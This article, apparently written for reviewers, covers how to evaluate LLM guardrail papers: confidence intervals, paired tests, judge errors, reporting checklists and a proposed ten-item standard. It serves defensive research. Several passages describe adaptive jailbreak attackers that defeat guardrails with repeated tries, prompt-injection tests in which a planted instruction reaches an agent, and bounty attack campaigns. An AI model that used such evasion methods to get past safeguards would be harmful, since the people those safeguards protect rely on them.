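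Authors should measure the judge's errors separately with and without the guardrail. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that anyone who reuses one set of error rates across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on each. The sample used to measure these errors also has to resemble the replies in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that error rates from a convenient but unrepresentative sample can make the correction for judge errors wrong.

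If authors can't collect two samples, they can still work out how much the judge's error rate would have to differ with and without the guardrail to overturn their conclusion. In the example, the guardrail would have no effect if the judge caught 80% of harmful replies without it but only 20% with it. That drop would be very large, but it is possible, since the judge in *Catching One in Five* caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns it was supposed to find.

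## How many test prompts a safety claim needs

In the invented paper, the system refused 98 of 100 harmful prompts, and the guardrail blocked none of the 50 benign ones. Another batch of prompts from the same sources would probably give different counts, and with samples this small, the true rates could differ noticeably from 98% and zero. Authors can show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

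### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks a share p of benign prompts. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

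For the 50 benign prompts, the rule gives 6% and the exact formula 5.8%. A guardrail that wrongly refuses one ordinary request in 17 would therefore pass this test one time in 20. (Software that reports a two-sided interval will put the upper end at 7.1%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

Small tests can still support modest claims. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan early drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with that treatment is below 31%.

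A result of zero harmful replies also depends on how hard the testers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. In a guardrail test, a judge that misses harmful replies can produce a zero even if the guardrail let some through.

### Choosing the number of prompts in advance

Authors can use the same formula to plan a test. This table shows how many independent benign prompts they need to put a 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate:

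| Upper bound | Prompts needed with no false alarm | Prompts needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A plan that allows no false alarms will fail many good guardrails. A guardrail with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the bottom row, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 prompts without a false alarm. With 10,000 prompts, authors could allow up to four false alarms and still show a rate below 0.1%, and this guardrail's chance of passing would rise to 44%.

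The same arithmetic applies to harmful replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, in which the model gives no harmful reply. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The test can therefore support a claim about fairly common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

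### When the usual formula fails

For 98 refusals out of 100, the exact interval, known as Clopper–Pearson, runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. Many papers instead use the textbook formula, which assumes that errors follow a normal curve. For an observed rate r, it is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

For 98 successes in 100 prompts, the normal-approximation (Wald) 95% interval is 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values and leaves out plausible ones. For 0 of 50, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains.

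*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The paper recommends the Wilson interval (93.0% to 99.4% in this example) or a simple Bayesian one, and describes Clopper–Pearson as wider than necessary. A reviewer could accept any of these.

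*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well when there are thousands of them.

The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results, doesn't solve the problem. If a test of 50 prompts has no errors, every resample will also have none. In their report on Gate, Goehausen and Sousa use 10,000 resamples for each interval, but they point out that the interval's width depends on the number of prompts, and they flag datasets with fewer than 200.

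F1 needs a different method for calculating intervals because it isn't a simple average. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small tests. Their alternative uses the counts of true and false positives and negatives, so any reader can calculate an interval if a paper reports all four.

### Two systems on the same prompts

Suppose the authors of the invented paper replace the middleware with a short safety instruction, and the model now refuses 91 of the same 100 harmful prompts. The exact interval for the instruction is 83.6% to 95.8%. It overlaps the middleware's interval, so a reader might conclude that the test can't separate the two. But separate intervals ignore the fact that both systems faced the same prompts. The full results might look like this:

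| | Refused with instruction | Answered with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with middleware | 90 | 8 |
| Answered with middleware | 1 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the nine prompts on which the systems differed and leaves out the 91 on which they agreed. If the systems were equally good, each of the nine would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 9)/2^9, or 3.9%. By the usual 5% convention, this counts as evidence that the middleware refuses more. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with the same 8-to-1 split among only 20 test items, and the probability there is also 3.9%.

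Readers can't run this test from the totals alone. A split of 9 to 2 would also give 98 and 91 refusals, but the probability would be 6.5%. Authors therefore need to report the split or release the result for each prompt.

Authors should also state which version of the test they used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version above is too cautious. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and would turn a p-value of 3.9% into 2.1%. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios they tested with no real difference. Authors should choose a version before they see the results, because a p-value of 6.5% under the exact version can be 3.9% under the mid-p version.

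Small differences take a lot of prompts to detect. If two systems disagree on a share d of prompts and the true difference between their rates is δ, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 (d − δ²)/δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With disagreement on 10% of prompts, a five-point difference takes about 310 prompts. A one-point difference, like the lead claimed in the second CourtGuard paper, takes about 7,800.

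### Variants of one template

Every calculation so far assumes independent prompts. Authors often produce many prompts by filling a few templates with different words, but a guardrail that wrongly flags one prompt will probably flag many other variants of the same template.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with maths problems. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.7 percentage points when each test used 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

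If each template has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu's correlation was about 0.74, so with ten variants the factor is 7.7, and 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Suppose a guardrail raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign prompts, made from 300 templates with ten variants each. With the same correlation, those prompts carry about as much information as 390 independent ones, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.8% instead of 0.1%.

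The correlation for guardrails may be very different. Qiu found only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. A test with no errors can't reveal the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count templates, which gives 0 errors in 300 templates and an upper bound of 1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) takes this approach. It bases its safety claim on finding no false signals in 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting components separately under different conditions gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that result as descriptive only.

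When a test contains groups of related questions, authors can calculate clustered standard errors to account for them. Miller found that these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and he recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Authors can also resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. Neither method can make up for having very few groups. With ten templates, Qiu's intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

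Jailbreak test prompts are often grouped by both request and attack. If authors put the same 100 harmful requests into each of nine attack templates, they get 900 prompts but only 100 different requests and nine different attacks.

### Repeated runs

A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result from 20 runs of each prompt. The runs used different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). A single run differed from the 20-run majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs differed for about 5%. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt.

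Three runs are still few for judging an individual prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful reply 10% of the time will produce none in three runs 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three runs for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, with a small subset accounting for most of the failures.

An average refusal rate of 99% could mean that a system fails occasionally on many prompts or every time on one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a refusal probability for each prompt. It can then report the lowest probability, or the number of prompts that the model refuses at least 95% of the time. The lowest probability is more useful to a reviewer because an attacker can reuse the prompt that works best.

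Repeated runs of one prompt don't count as extra prompts. Five runs of 100 prompts give 500 replies, but Miller advises averaging the runs for each prompt and calculating the confidence interval from the 100 averages. In his worked example, a second run per prompt cuts the variance by a third, and more runs can cut it by two-thirds at most. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the variance, so a fixed budget is usually better spent on new prompts.

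He also warns against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. This changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A guardrail tested at temperature zero is a different system from one that runs at a higher temperature.

Authors don't need to write the statistics code themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table with the result for each test item and computes intervals and paired tests, correcting for grouping and multiple comparisons.

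### The best of many configurations

Guardrail developers usually try several thresholds, prompts or models and report the best. Suppose they test 20 configurations on 100 attacks, and each has a true detection rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 95% on average, by luck. Real configurations tend to miss some of the same attacks, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

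The simplest remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of prompts and report its results on another. Authors who use the same set for both can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false conclusion by the number of configurations. With 20 configurations, that chance falls from 5% to 0.25% for each, and showing an error rate below 1% takes 597 prompts with no errors instead of 299.

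*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to guardrails that consist of an LLM with written instructions. One of its methods generates 20 sets of instructions and calculates a corrected upper bound on the share of attacks that each would miss. It then considers only the sets whose bound is below a chosen limit and picks the one that blocks the fewest benign inputs. In 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings, no set qualified and the method returned nothing, which is better than making an unsupported safety claim.

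### What a larger sample can't show

These intervals apply to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If a guardrail catches all of 3,000 independent attacks sampled from a public collection, it probably misses fewer than about 0.1% of the attacks in that collection. The bound does not apply to an adaptive attacker who searches for attacks the guardrail misses.

Jawad and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of attacks. They also tested attackers who could try many variants of each attack. Instructions from MIPROv2, an optimiser that offers no such guarantee, missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test and about 80% when the attacker had 40 tries. Their own strictest instructions missed at most 7%, even after 100 tries. But this test used only 30 starting attacks, so the true miss rate could be close to 20%. The same instructions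 also blocked 42% of benign texts.

Skilled attackers can provide evidence that random prompts can't. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and authors who rely on this argument would need evidence for their own attackers' success rates.

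## What reproducibility checklists ask for and whether they work

The main conferences on machine learning and language processing already require authors to fill in a checklist about their experiments. These checklists cover sample sizes and error bars fairly well, but mostly omit baselines, false positives and adaptive attacks, which guardrail papers often leave out too.

### Three checklists for authors

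*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made compulsory in 2019. Authors mark yes, no or not applicable to indicate whether they give the sample size behind each table or figure, explain any excluded data, define the measure they used, state the exact number of runs and show error bars.

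In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist, which borrowed some of the older one's wording (NeurIPS, 2021). The current version has 16 items. The most relevant to guardrail papers is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including how far the results can be expected to generalise. NeurIPS (2026) warns authors in its template that reviewers will think badly of a "no" here. But authors answer this question about their own abstract, and few would submit one they thought overstated their results.

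The item on error bars is more concrete. NeurIPS tells authors to avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as a negative error rate. That would rule out the textbook interval for the invented paper's refusal rate, which extends above 100%. The "Safeguards" item covers only whether authors who release a risky model or dataset have restricted its use. Authors could therefore answer "not applicable" and still claim that their guardrail makes hospitals safe.

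ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used for the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), goes further on tuning and on how results are calculated. Authors should say which data they used to choose their settings, which normally shouldn't be the test data, and report the results of their search, including unsuccessful attempts. They should also say whether a result comes from one run, an average or the best of several. Because implementations of a metric differ, they should name the one they used. In a guardrail paper, this would show which of the several versions of F1 was used. The questions about human annotators cover instructions, recruitment, pay and demographics, but not how often the annotators agreed.

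### Closer matches in medicine and model reports

STARD, the reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy in medicine, is the closest in purpose to a checklist for guardrail papers. Guardrails, like medical tests, can produce both false positives and false negatives, and STARD calls for a table of test results against patients' true condition. A guardrail paper that followed it couldn't easily leave out false positives. STARD would be less helpful for adaptive attacks, because few medical tests have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

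Health researchers have also started to write checklists for LLMs. Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025), in *ELEVATE-GenAI*, reviewed 30 studies and guidance documents, including REFORMS, a consensus checklist for machine learning more broadly, before writing a checklist for health economics. Security and privacy was the least covered of the ten topics they looked for. Their accuracy item lists precision, recall, F1 and AUC as examples of suitable measures, so a guardrail paper could satisfy it with AUC alone, the habit that Jia and colleagues criticised.

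*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI companies' model release reports should describe benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. On each of its 28 criteria, a reader can give a report 1 for full credit, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, or 0 for missing the minimum. If a test uses an automated judge, the report meets the minimum by saying whether anyone checked the judge against human experts or another judge, and by briefly describing any human graders. Full credit also requires a statistic for the level of agreement in that check.

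Two of the criteria require a report to state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also state how much effort they spent trying, for example in hours. McCaslin and colleagues want this because an active safeguard can hide what a model can do. In a guardrail paper, readers could learn from the same information whether the authors had tested the system without the guardrail.

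McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models with and without safeguards, but they warn that the two versions may differ in other ways. In two of OpenAI's tests, a model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because training the latter to be more compliant also made it less capable. Researchers testing a guardrail can avoid this problem by running the same model with the filter on and off.

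STREAM lets a report earn full credit without an ablation or validation of its automated judge if the report explains why they are missing. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as outside readers have enough information to see the flaws. A high score therefore means that a report is informative, and reading it as a safety rating would be a mistake.

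The standard also counts only what the report itself contains. If a company uses a public benchmark with published human scores, it has to repeat those scores in the report to get credit for them. Under an equivalent rule, a guardrail paper would get no credit for a false-positive rate that appears only on the product's website.

This table compares the four instruments on facts that a guardrail paper ought to report:

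| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2026 | NLP checklist | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test prompts | yes | in part (data splits) | yes | yes |
| Uncertainty | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| How authors chose the threshold | yes, as a setting | yes, as a setting | yes, as a setting | no |
| Exact model version | in part (software dependencies) | yes | yes | yes |
| Undefended baseline | no | no | no | in part (which safeguards were active) |
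| False-positive rate | no | no | no | no |
| Ablation | no | no | no | yes, or a reason for having none |
| Adaptive attack | no | no | no | in part (attempts to get past safeguards) |
| Judge checked against people | no | no | no | yes, or a reason for not checking |

The first four rows apply to almost any experiment, so general checklists cover them. The other five matter for guardrails in particular, and none of them appear in the three conference checklists. The omission is understandable, because those checklists also have to suit papers on robot control or translation.

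Suppose the invented middleware paper had never tested the model without the middleware. It could still truthfully report that it used 100 prompts from a public set, define a refusal, state the number of runs and give an interval of 93.0% to 99.8%. The paper would do well on all three conference checklists, but readers would not learn that the bare model refuses 84 of the same prompts. Under STREAM, the paper would at least have to state whether the system had been tested with different safeguards, or with none.

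Even STREAM gives little guidance on attackers. McCaslin and colleagues designed the first version for benchmarks and say it isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which people probe a system for weaknesses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) likewise excludes tests of safeguards. A reviewer who wants details of an adaptive attack will have to ask for them with little support from either document.

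### A standard for the safeguard itself

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which has a similar name but a different purpose. FAR.AI is a research organisation that tests the security of AI models. Its standard applies to a model's safeguards themselves, not to what has been written about them. The safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

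Whether a system meets this standard doesn't depend on how fully its developers report their work. Timm and colleagues themselves say that meeting it doesn't show that a system is secure. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that change in response to the target's replies, so it doesn't replace an adaptive test. The definition also sets no limit on wrong refusals, so a model that refused every request would meet it.

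Reviewers should treat a claim that a guardrail meets the FAR.AI standard like any other safety claim. The authors still need to report which version of the standard they used, how many attacks they tried and how they judged the replies.

### What conferences tell reviewers

Reviewer instructions sometimes call for more than the author checklist does. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for "use-inspired" papers, whose main contribution is to meet the needs of a particular application. It tells reviewers that a new method in such a paper should be compared with common approaches that don't use machine learning and with baseline methods that do. For a hospital guardrail, those would be a keyword filter and a small trained classifier.

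But authors choose the category, and a guardrail paper could just as well be submitted as "general". Reviewers of general papers get broader questions, such as whether experiments or theory support the claims well. A reviewer can use that question to ask for any missing number in the table above, but only if they know what is missing.

NeurIPS has stricter rules for papers about evaluations and datasets. In 2026 it told reviewers to reject an evaluation tool submitted without code unless the authors had a convincing reason. Reviewers also receive an automated report on each new dataset, which checks, for example, whether the links work. NeurIPS tells them that the report doesn't replace their own judgement.

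Some of the firmest rules at security conferences concern ethics. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 ethics requirements of six venues, including USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. All six reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to weigh benefits against harms and to list either their mitigations or the risks they have left in place. A guardrail paper could meet all these requirements without reporting a false-positive rate. But the comparison covers only ethics rules, so the venues may have separate rules about measurement.

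### Did papers change?

The best-documented case is the NeurIPS programme of 2019. It had three parts: the checklist, a policy on releasing code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues compare code release there with the year before and with ICML, another large machine-learning conference:

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
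|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | allowed as supplementary material | not given | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise from under half to about three-quarters in one year is large, but the comparison has no control group. The conference introduced all three parts around the same time, so the figures don't isolate the checklist's contribution. ICML reached 67% in the same year under its own policy. Authors across the field may have been releasing more code anyway, or any policy that encouraged it may have worked.

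The increase within 2019, from 40% to 74.4%, is also hard to interpret. The first figure covers all submissions and the second only accepted papers, which may have included code more often when they were first submitted.

Pineau and colleagues' data also give reason to doubt authors' checklist answers. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some of the other reviewers may not have looked. Authors answered "not applicable" on error bars for 36% of submissions, though for 89% they said they had described how they ran experiments. So for at least a quarter of all submissions, authors said both that they had described experiments and that error bars didn't apply.

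Reviewers said that code was available in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the cases where it was available. Of the reviewers asked, 34% said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

Submissions with "yes" answers to many of the checklist items also had higher acceptance rates, and those with code got higher scores. The link between code and scores is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸), but with thousands of papers even a small difference can produce a p-value like that. These links also don't show that filling in a checklist improves a paper. Careful authors probably run better experiments and can also tick more items, and Pineau and colleagues warn that a paper's topic or its reviewers' expectations could explain the pattern.

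Acceptance is a poor measure of a paper's quality. In a 2014 experiment that Pineau and colleagues describe, NeurIPS had two groups of reviewers assess the same papers independently, and the groups disagreed about 57% of the accepted papers. Because decisions are this noisy, a checklist could make papers much better with no visible effect on acceptance. It could also influence reviewers' decisions even if the papers were no better.

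Medicine has used checklists for longer than machine learning has. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review of CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, which found more complete reporting on 22 checklist items. This is encouraging, though a more completely reported trial isn't necessarily a better one. If the journals that adopted CONSORT were already stricter than others, the checklist also doesn't explain the whole difference.

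They also mention the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has reduced deaths and complications. The comparison with research papers is weaker than it looks, because a surgical team goes through its list before and during the operation, when it can still prevent a mistake. Many authors probably fill in theirs just before the deadline, when there is no time to run a missing baseline. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its checklist early, saying this is likely to improve how they do the research.

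Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. They leave open whether authors answer the checklist accurately and how it affects finished papers. Fleurence and colleagues likewise say that their newer checklist still needs testing for validity and usability. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an LLM that checks authors' answers, but the 234 papers in the trial came from volunteers, who may have been more careful than most authors.

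A conference could better test whether checklists work by asking a random half of its authors to report a false-positive rate and an undefended baseline. Readers who don't know which half a paper belongs to would then count the omissions in the final versions. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so this wouldn't be unusual there.

### Box-ticking, burden and substance

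Critics of checklists say that authors tick boxes without changing anything, and the error-bar answers from 2019 suggest that this happens. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent it by making their questions specific. They ask whether a report gives the question-writers' experience in the field and whether it says if anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Almost any sentence would satisfy a vaguer question, such as whether the report describes how a test was developed. They also had five people score two real model reports using a late draft of the criteria, then reworded the unclear ones.

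ACL Rolling Review relies more on making checklist answers public. Authors have to name the section of the paper that supports each "yes", and misleading answers can get a paper rejected without review. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists as an appendix. Any reader can then check the answers against the paper, although someone still has to do it.

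Both conference systems let authors answer "no" if they give a reason, which makes honest answers more likely but also allows weak excuses. One acceptable reason NeurIPS suggests is that error bars would take too much computing. That is reasonable for a model that takes weeks to train, but not for a detection rate, because anyone can calculate an interval from the number of prompts and the number detected.

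The second common complaint is the burden on authors, especially in small groups. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for all the STREAM criteria and say many take only a few sentences. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't count towards the nine-page limit. Pineau and colleagues report that submissions rose by nearly 40% in the year the programme began, so it can't have put many authors off, though the field was growing quickly anyway.

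These replies are about the work of writing things down. Running the experiments is a bigger burden, and how much bigger depends heavily on which rows of the table above are missing. Running 300 benign prompts through a filter takes little time or money, and so does repeating a test with the filter off. An adaptive attack takes far more of both, but a group without the resources for one can make a narrower claim.

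Some authors can't publish what a checklist asks for. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with confidential data also report results on a public dataset, which a hospital testing a guardrail on patients' messages could easily do. Most papers with industry authors at NeurIPS 2019 reported providing code by the final deadline, although companies often object that their code is proprietary. If details might help an attacker, STREAM lets a company show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

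The most serious objection is that checklists reward documentation without measuring the quality of the documented work. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers that present LLM agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 57% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. The audit suggests that a question such as "Did you discuss the risks?" will get many more good answers than "What did you do about them?" It doesn't show that the 2026 ethics rules have failed, because most of the papers came out before them.

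The third part of the NeurIPS programme did check substance. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 of the roughly 1,420 accepted papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. This took far more work than reading a checklist but covered only a small share of the conference. For most papers, a reviewer's reading is the only check on substance before publication. Good documentation makes that reading more useful. If researchers report that nobody tested their system without the guardrail, a reviewer can ask for the test or make them cut the claim.

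A fixed list can also go out of date or omit something important. Evertz and colleagues, who found at least one pitfall in every paper they audited, don't intend their guidelines as a fixed checklist and keep current advice in an online appendix. This suits a field where a commercial model can change between a paper's submission and its publication, but it is less convenient for reviewers, who need to hold every author to the same requirements. McCaslin and colleagues also expect to revise STREAM, but they number its versions, so authors can state which one they followed.

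## A minimum reporting standard and how to reach a verdict

The existing checklists leave out most of what a guardrail paper has to show, so reviewers need one made for guardrails. The ten items below are a proposed checklist. No conference or journal has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it improves papers. Its layout comes from STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues), which gives a minimum, a fuller version and a justification for each criterion.

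### The ten items

| Item | Minimum | Stronger form | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and threat model | One sentence naming the system and the harm and, if the claim covers attackers, what they want, know and can do | A result, stated before the test, that would refute the claim | A claim that no test could contradict |
| 2. Versions and configuration | The dated version of every model, the guardrail's instructions or policy, and its threshold | Code that runs the whole system with one command | Comparing two different systems without noticing |
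| 3. Baselines | The same prompts with the guardrail off, and with a cheap substitute such as a short safety instruction | Rival guardrails, rerun at the same false-positive rate | Crediting the guardrail with the model's refusals |
| 4. Error rates | Detection rate and false-positive rate at one threshold, chosen on other data | Detection rates at several low false-positive rates | An AUC or F1 that hides the errors users will meet |
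| 5. Benign prompts | Source and number, with separate results for ordinary and suspicious-looking prompts | A random sample of the service's own traffic, and benign text in the attack's format | A system that looks safe because it refuses everything |
| 6. Attack set | Source and number, and any overlap with the data used for training or for choosing the threshold | Whole datasets held out | Mistaking memory for detection |
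| 7. Adaptive attack | Who attacked, what they knew, attempts per request, budget and stopping rule | Outsiders who have read the full design, and success rates at several numbers of attempts | Treating a fixed list as if it were an attacker |
| 8. Labels and judge | The written policy, and the judge's error rates on a random sample that people labelled | Separate error rates with and without the guardrail | Mistaking a judge's errors for safety |
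| 9. Ablation | Results with each part alone and with each part removed | Each elaborate part replaced with a trivial one, on two test sets | Crediting parts that do nothing |
| 10. Numbers and costs | The counts behind every rate, 95% intervals, and the delay on benign prompts | Results for each prompt, repeated runs and computing cost | Mistaking luck for improvement |

Each of the four kinds of claim needs a different selection:

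| Item | The detector classifies well | The system is safer | The guardrail beats the alternatives | The guardrail withstands attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Baselines | cheap substitute only | yes | yes, plus the alternatives it names | guardrail off, under the same attack |
| 4. Error rates | yes | yes, with refusals counted for the whole system | yes | yes |
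| 7. Adaptive attack | no | no | no | yes |
| 8. Labels and judge | labels only | yes | yes | yes |
| 9. Ablation | if the paper credits a part | if the paper credits a part | if the paper credits a part | if the paper credits a part |

A paper without an adaptive attack can meet the standard, as long as it makes no claim about attackers. Its abstract should still mention that nobody ran one, because many readers will take "blocks 97% of attacks" as a claim about attackers.

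Most of the minimum standard takes little time or money to meet. Authors already know what goes into items 1 and 2 and much of item 6. For items 3 to 5, they could send 100 harmful and 300 benign prompts through three versions of the system (guardrail on, guardrail off, safety instruction instead), for a total of 1,200 model calls. Checking a judge requires reading a few hundred replies. Only adaptive attacks and reruns of rival guardrails take much time or money.

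### Claims, code and attacks that fail

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for companies that build the most capable models, also starts from the claim. The institute suggests turning a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use. Unlike the rule, which only covers what users may do, the requirement covers the system itself, so a single test can contradict it. The institute also wants developers to state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make.

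McCaslin and colleagues ask what result would falsify a report's conclusions, and whether anyone registered it in advance. For a guardrail, the authors might state before testing that they will withdraw the claim if the system answers more than 5 of the 100 harmful prompts or refuses more than 2% of ordinary ones. That stops them from deciding afterwards that whatever result they got was good enough.

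Released code matters because a written description rarely contains everything needed to rebuild a system. Carlini and colleagues mention a group that spent five times as long rebuilding published defences for image classifiers as evaluating them.

A failed attack needs checking, because it might have failed even without the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack on an undefended system, where it should succeed, and confirming that a bigger attack budget raises the success rate. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, no attack succeeded on office tasks even with the defence off, so they had to do a similar check. They read the record of a representative run and found that the planted instruction had reached the model, which did not follow it. The model could also achieve three of the six attack goals when they asked it directly. The zero success rate was therefore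 real, but it came from the model and can't count as evidence for Progent.

Attack effort is also easy to overstate. In the bounty programme for their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. Otherwise, people who had joined to use the model for something else would have inflated the number of attack queries. They also had models without safeguards answer each harmful request, and used those answers to set how much detail a reply needed to count as a success. This is a useful addition to item 8 because it gives the judge a more definite criterion than "harmful".

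### When authors can't supply an item

Some papers have good reasons for leaving out evidence, but the evidence is still missing, so authors should offer substitute evidence and narrow the claim to what it supports.

A company's own users' messages may be the best possible benign prompts, but the company may have no right to publish them. It can still publish how it sampled them, from what period, how many there were, who labelled them and how many the guardrail flagged. Writing "Internal testing shows a low false-positive rate" is not a substitute for these details. The company should also run the same guardrail, at the same threshold, on a public set, so that outsiders can check at least one figure.

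An outside tester would be better still. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on data the developers never see. Its first three tasks all involve images, so it doesn't cover LLM guardrails yet. But a hospital could make a similar arrangement with a guardrail's developer, run the guardrail on its own messages, and publish the counts.

Attack prompts may be too risky to publish, but the paper should still report the counts, attempts and budgets, which aren't. Reviewers can accept several arrangements for the prompts, though some are much better than others. Planning for this is now a normal part of designing a benchmark. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has separate sections on release controls, protecting attack details, and access for people who want to reproduce or audit the results.

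*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a good way to release its 1,554 prompts. Anyone can get the code, while researchers doing defensive work apply for the prompt text through a public hosting site. The maintainers of the four source benchmarks get 14 days to review the release before anyone gains access.

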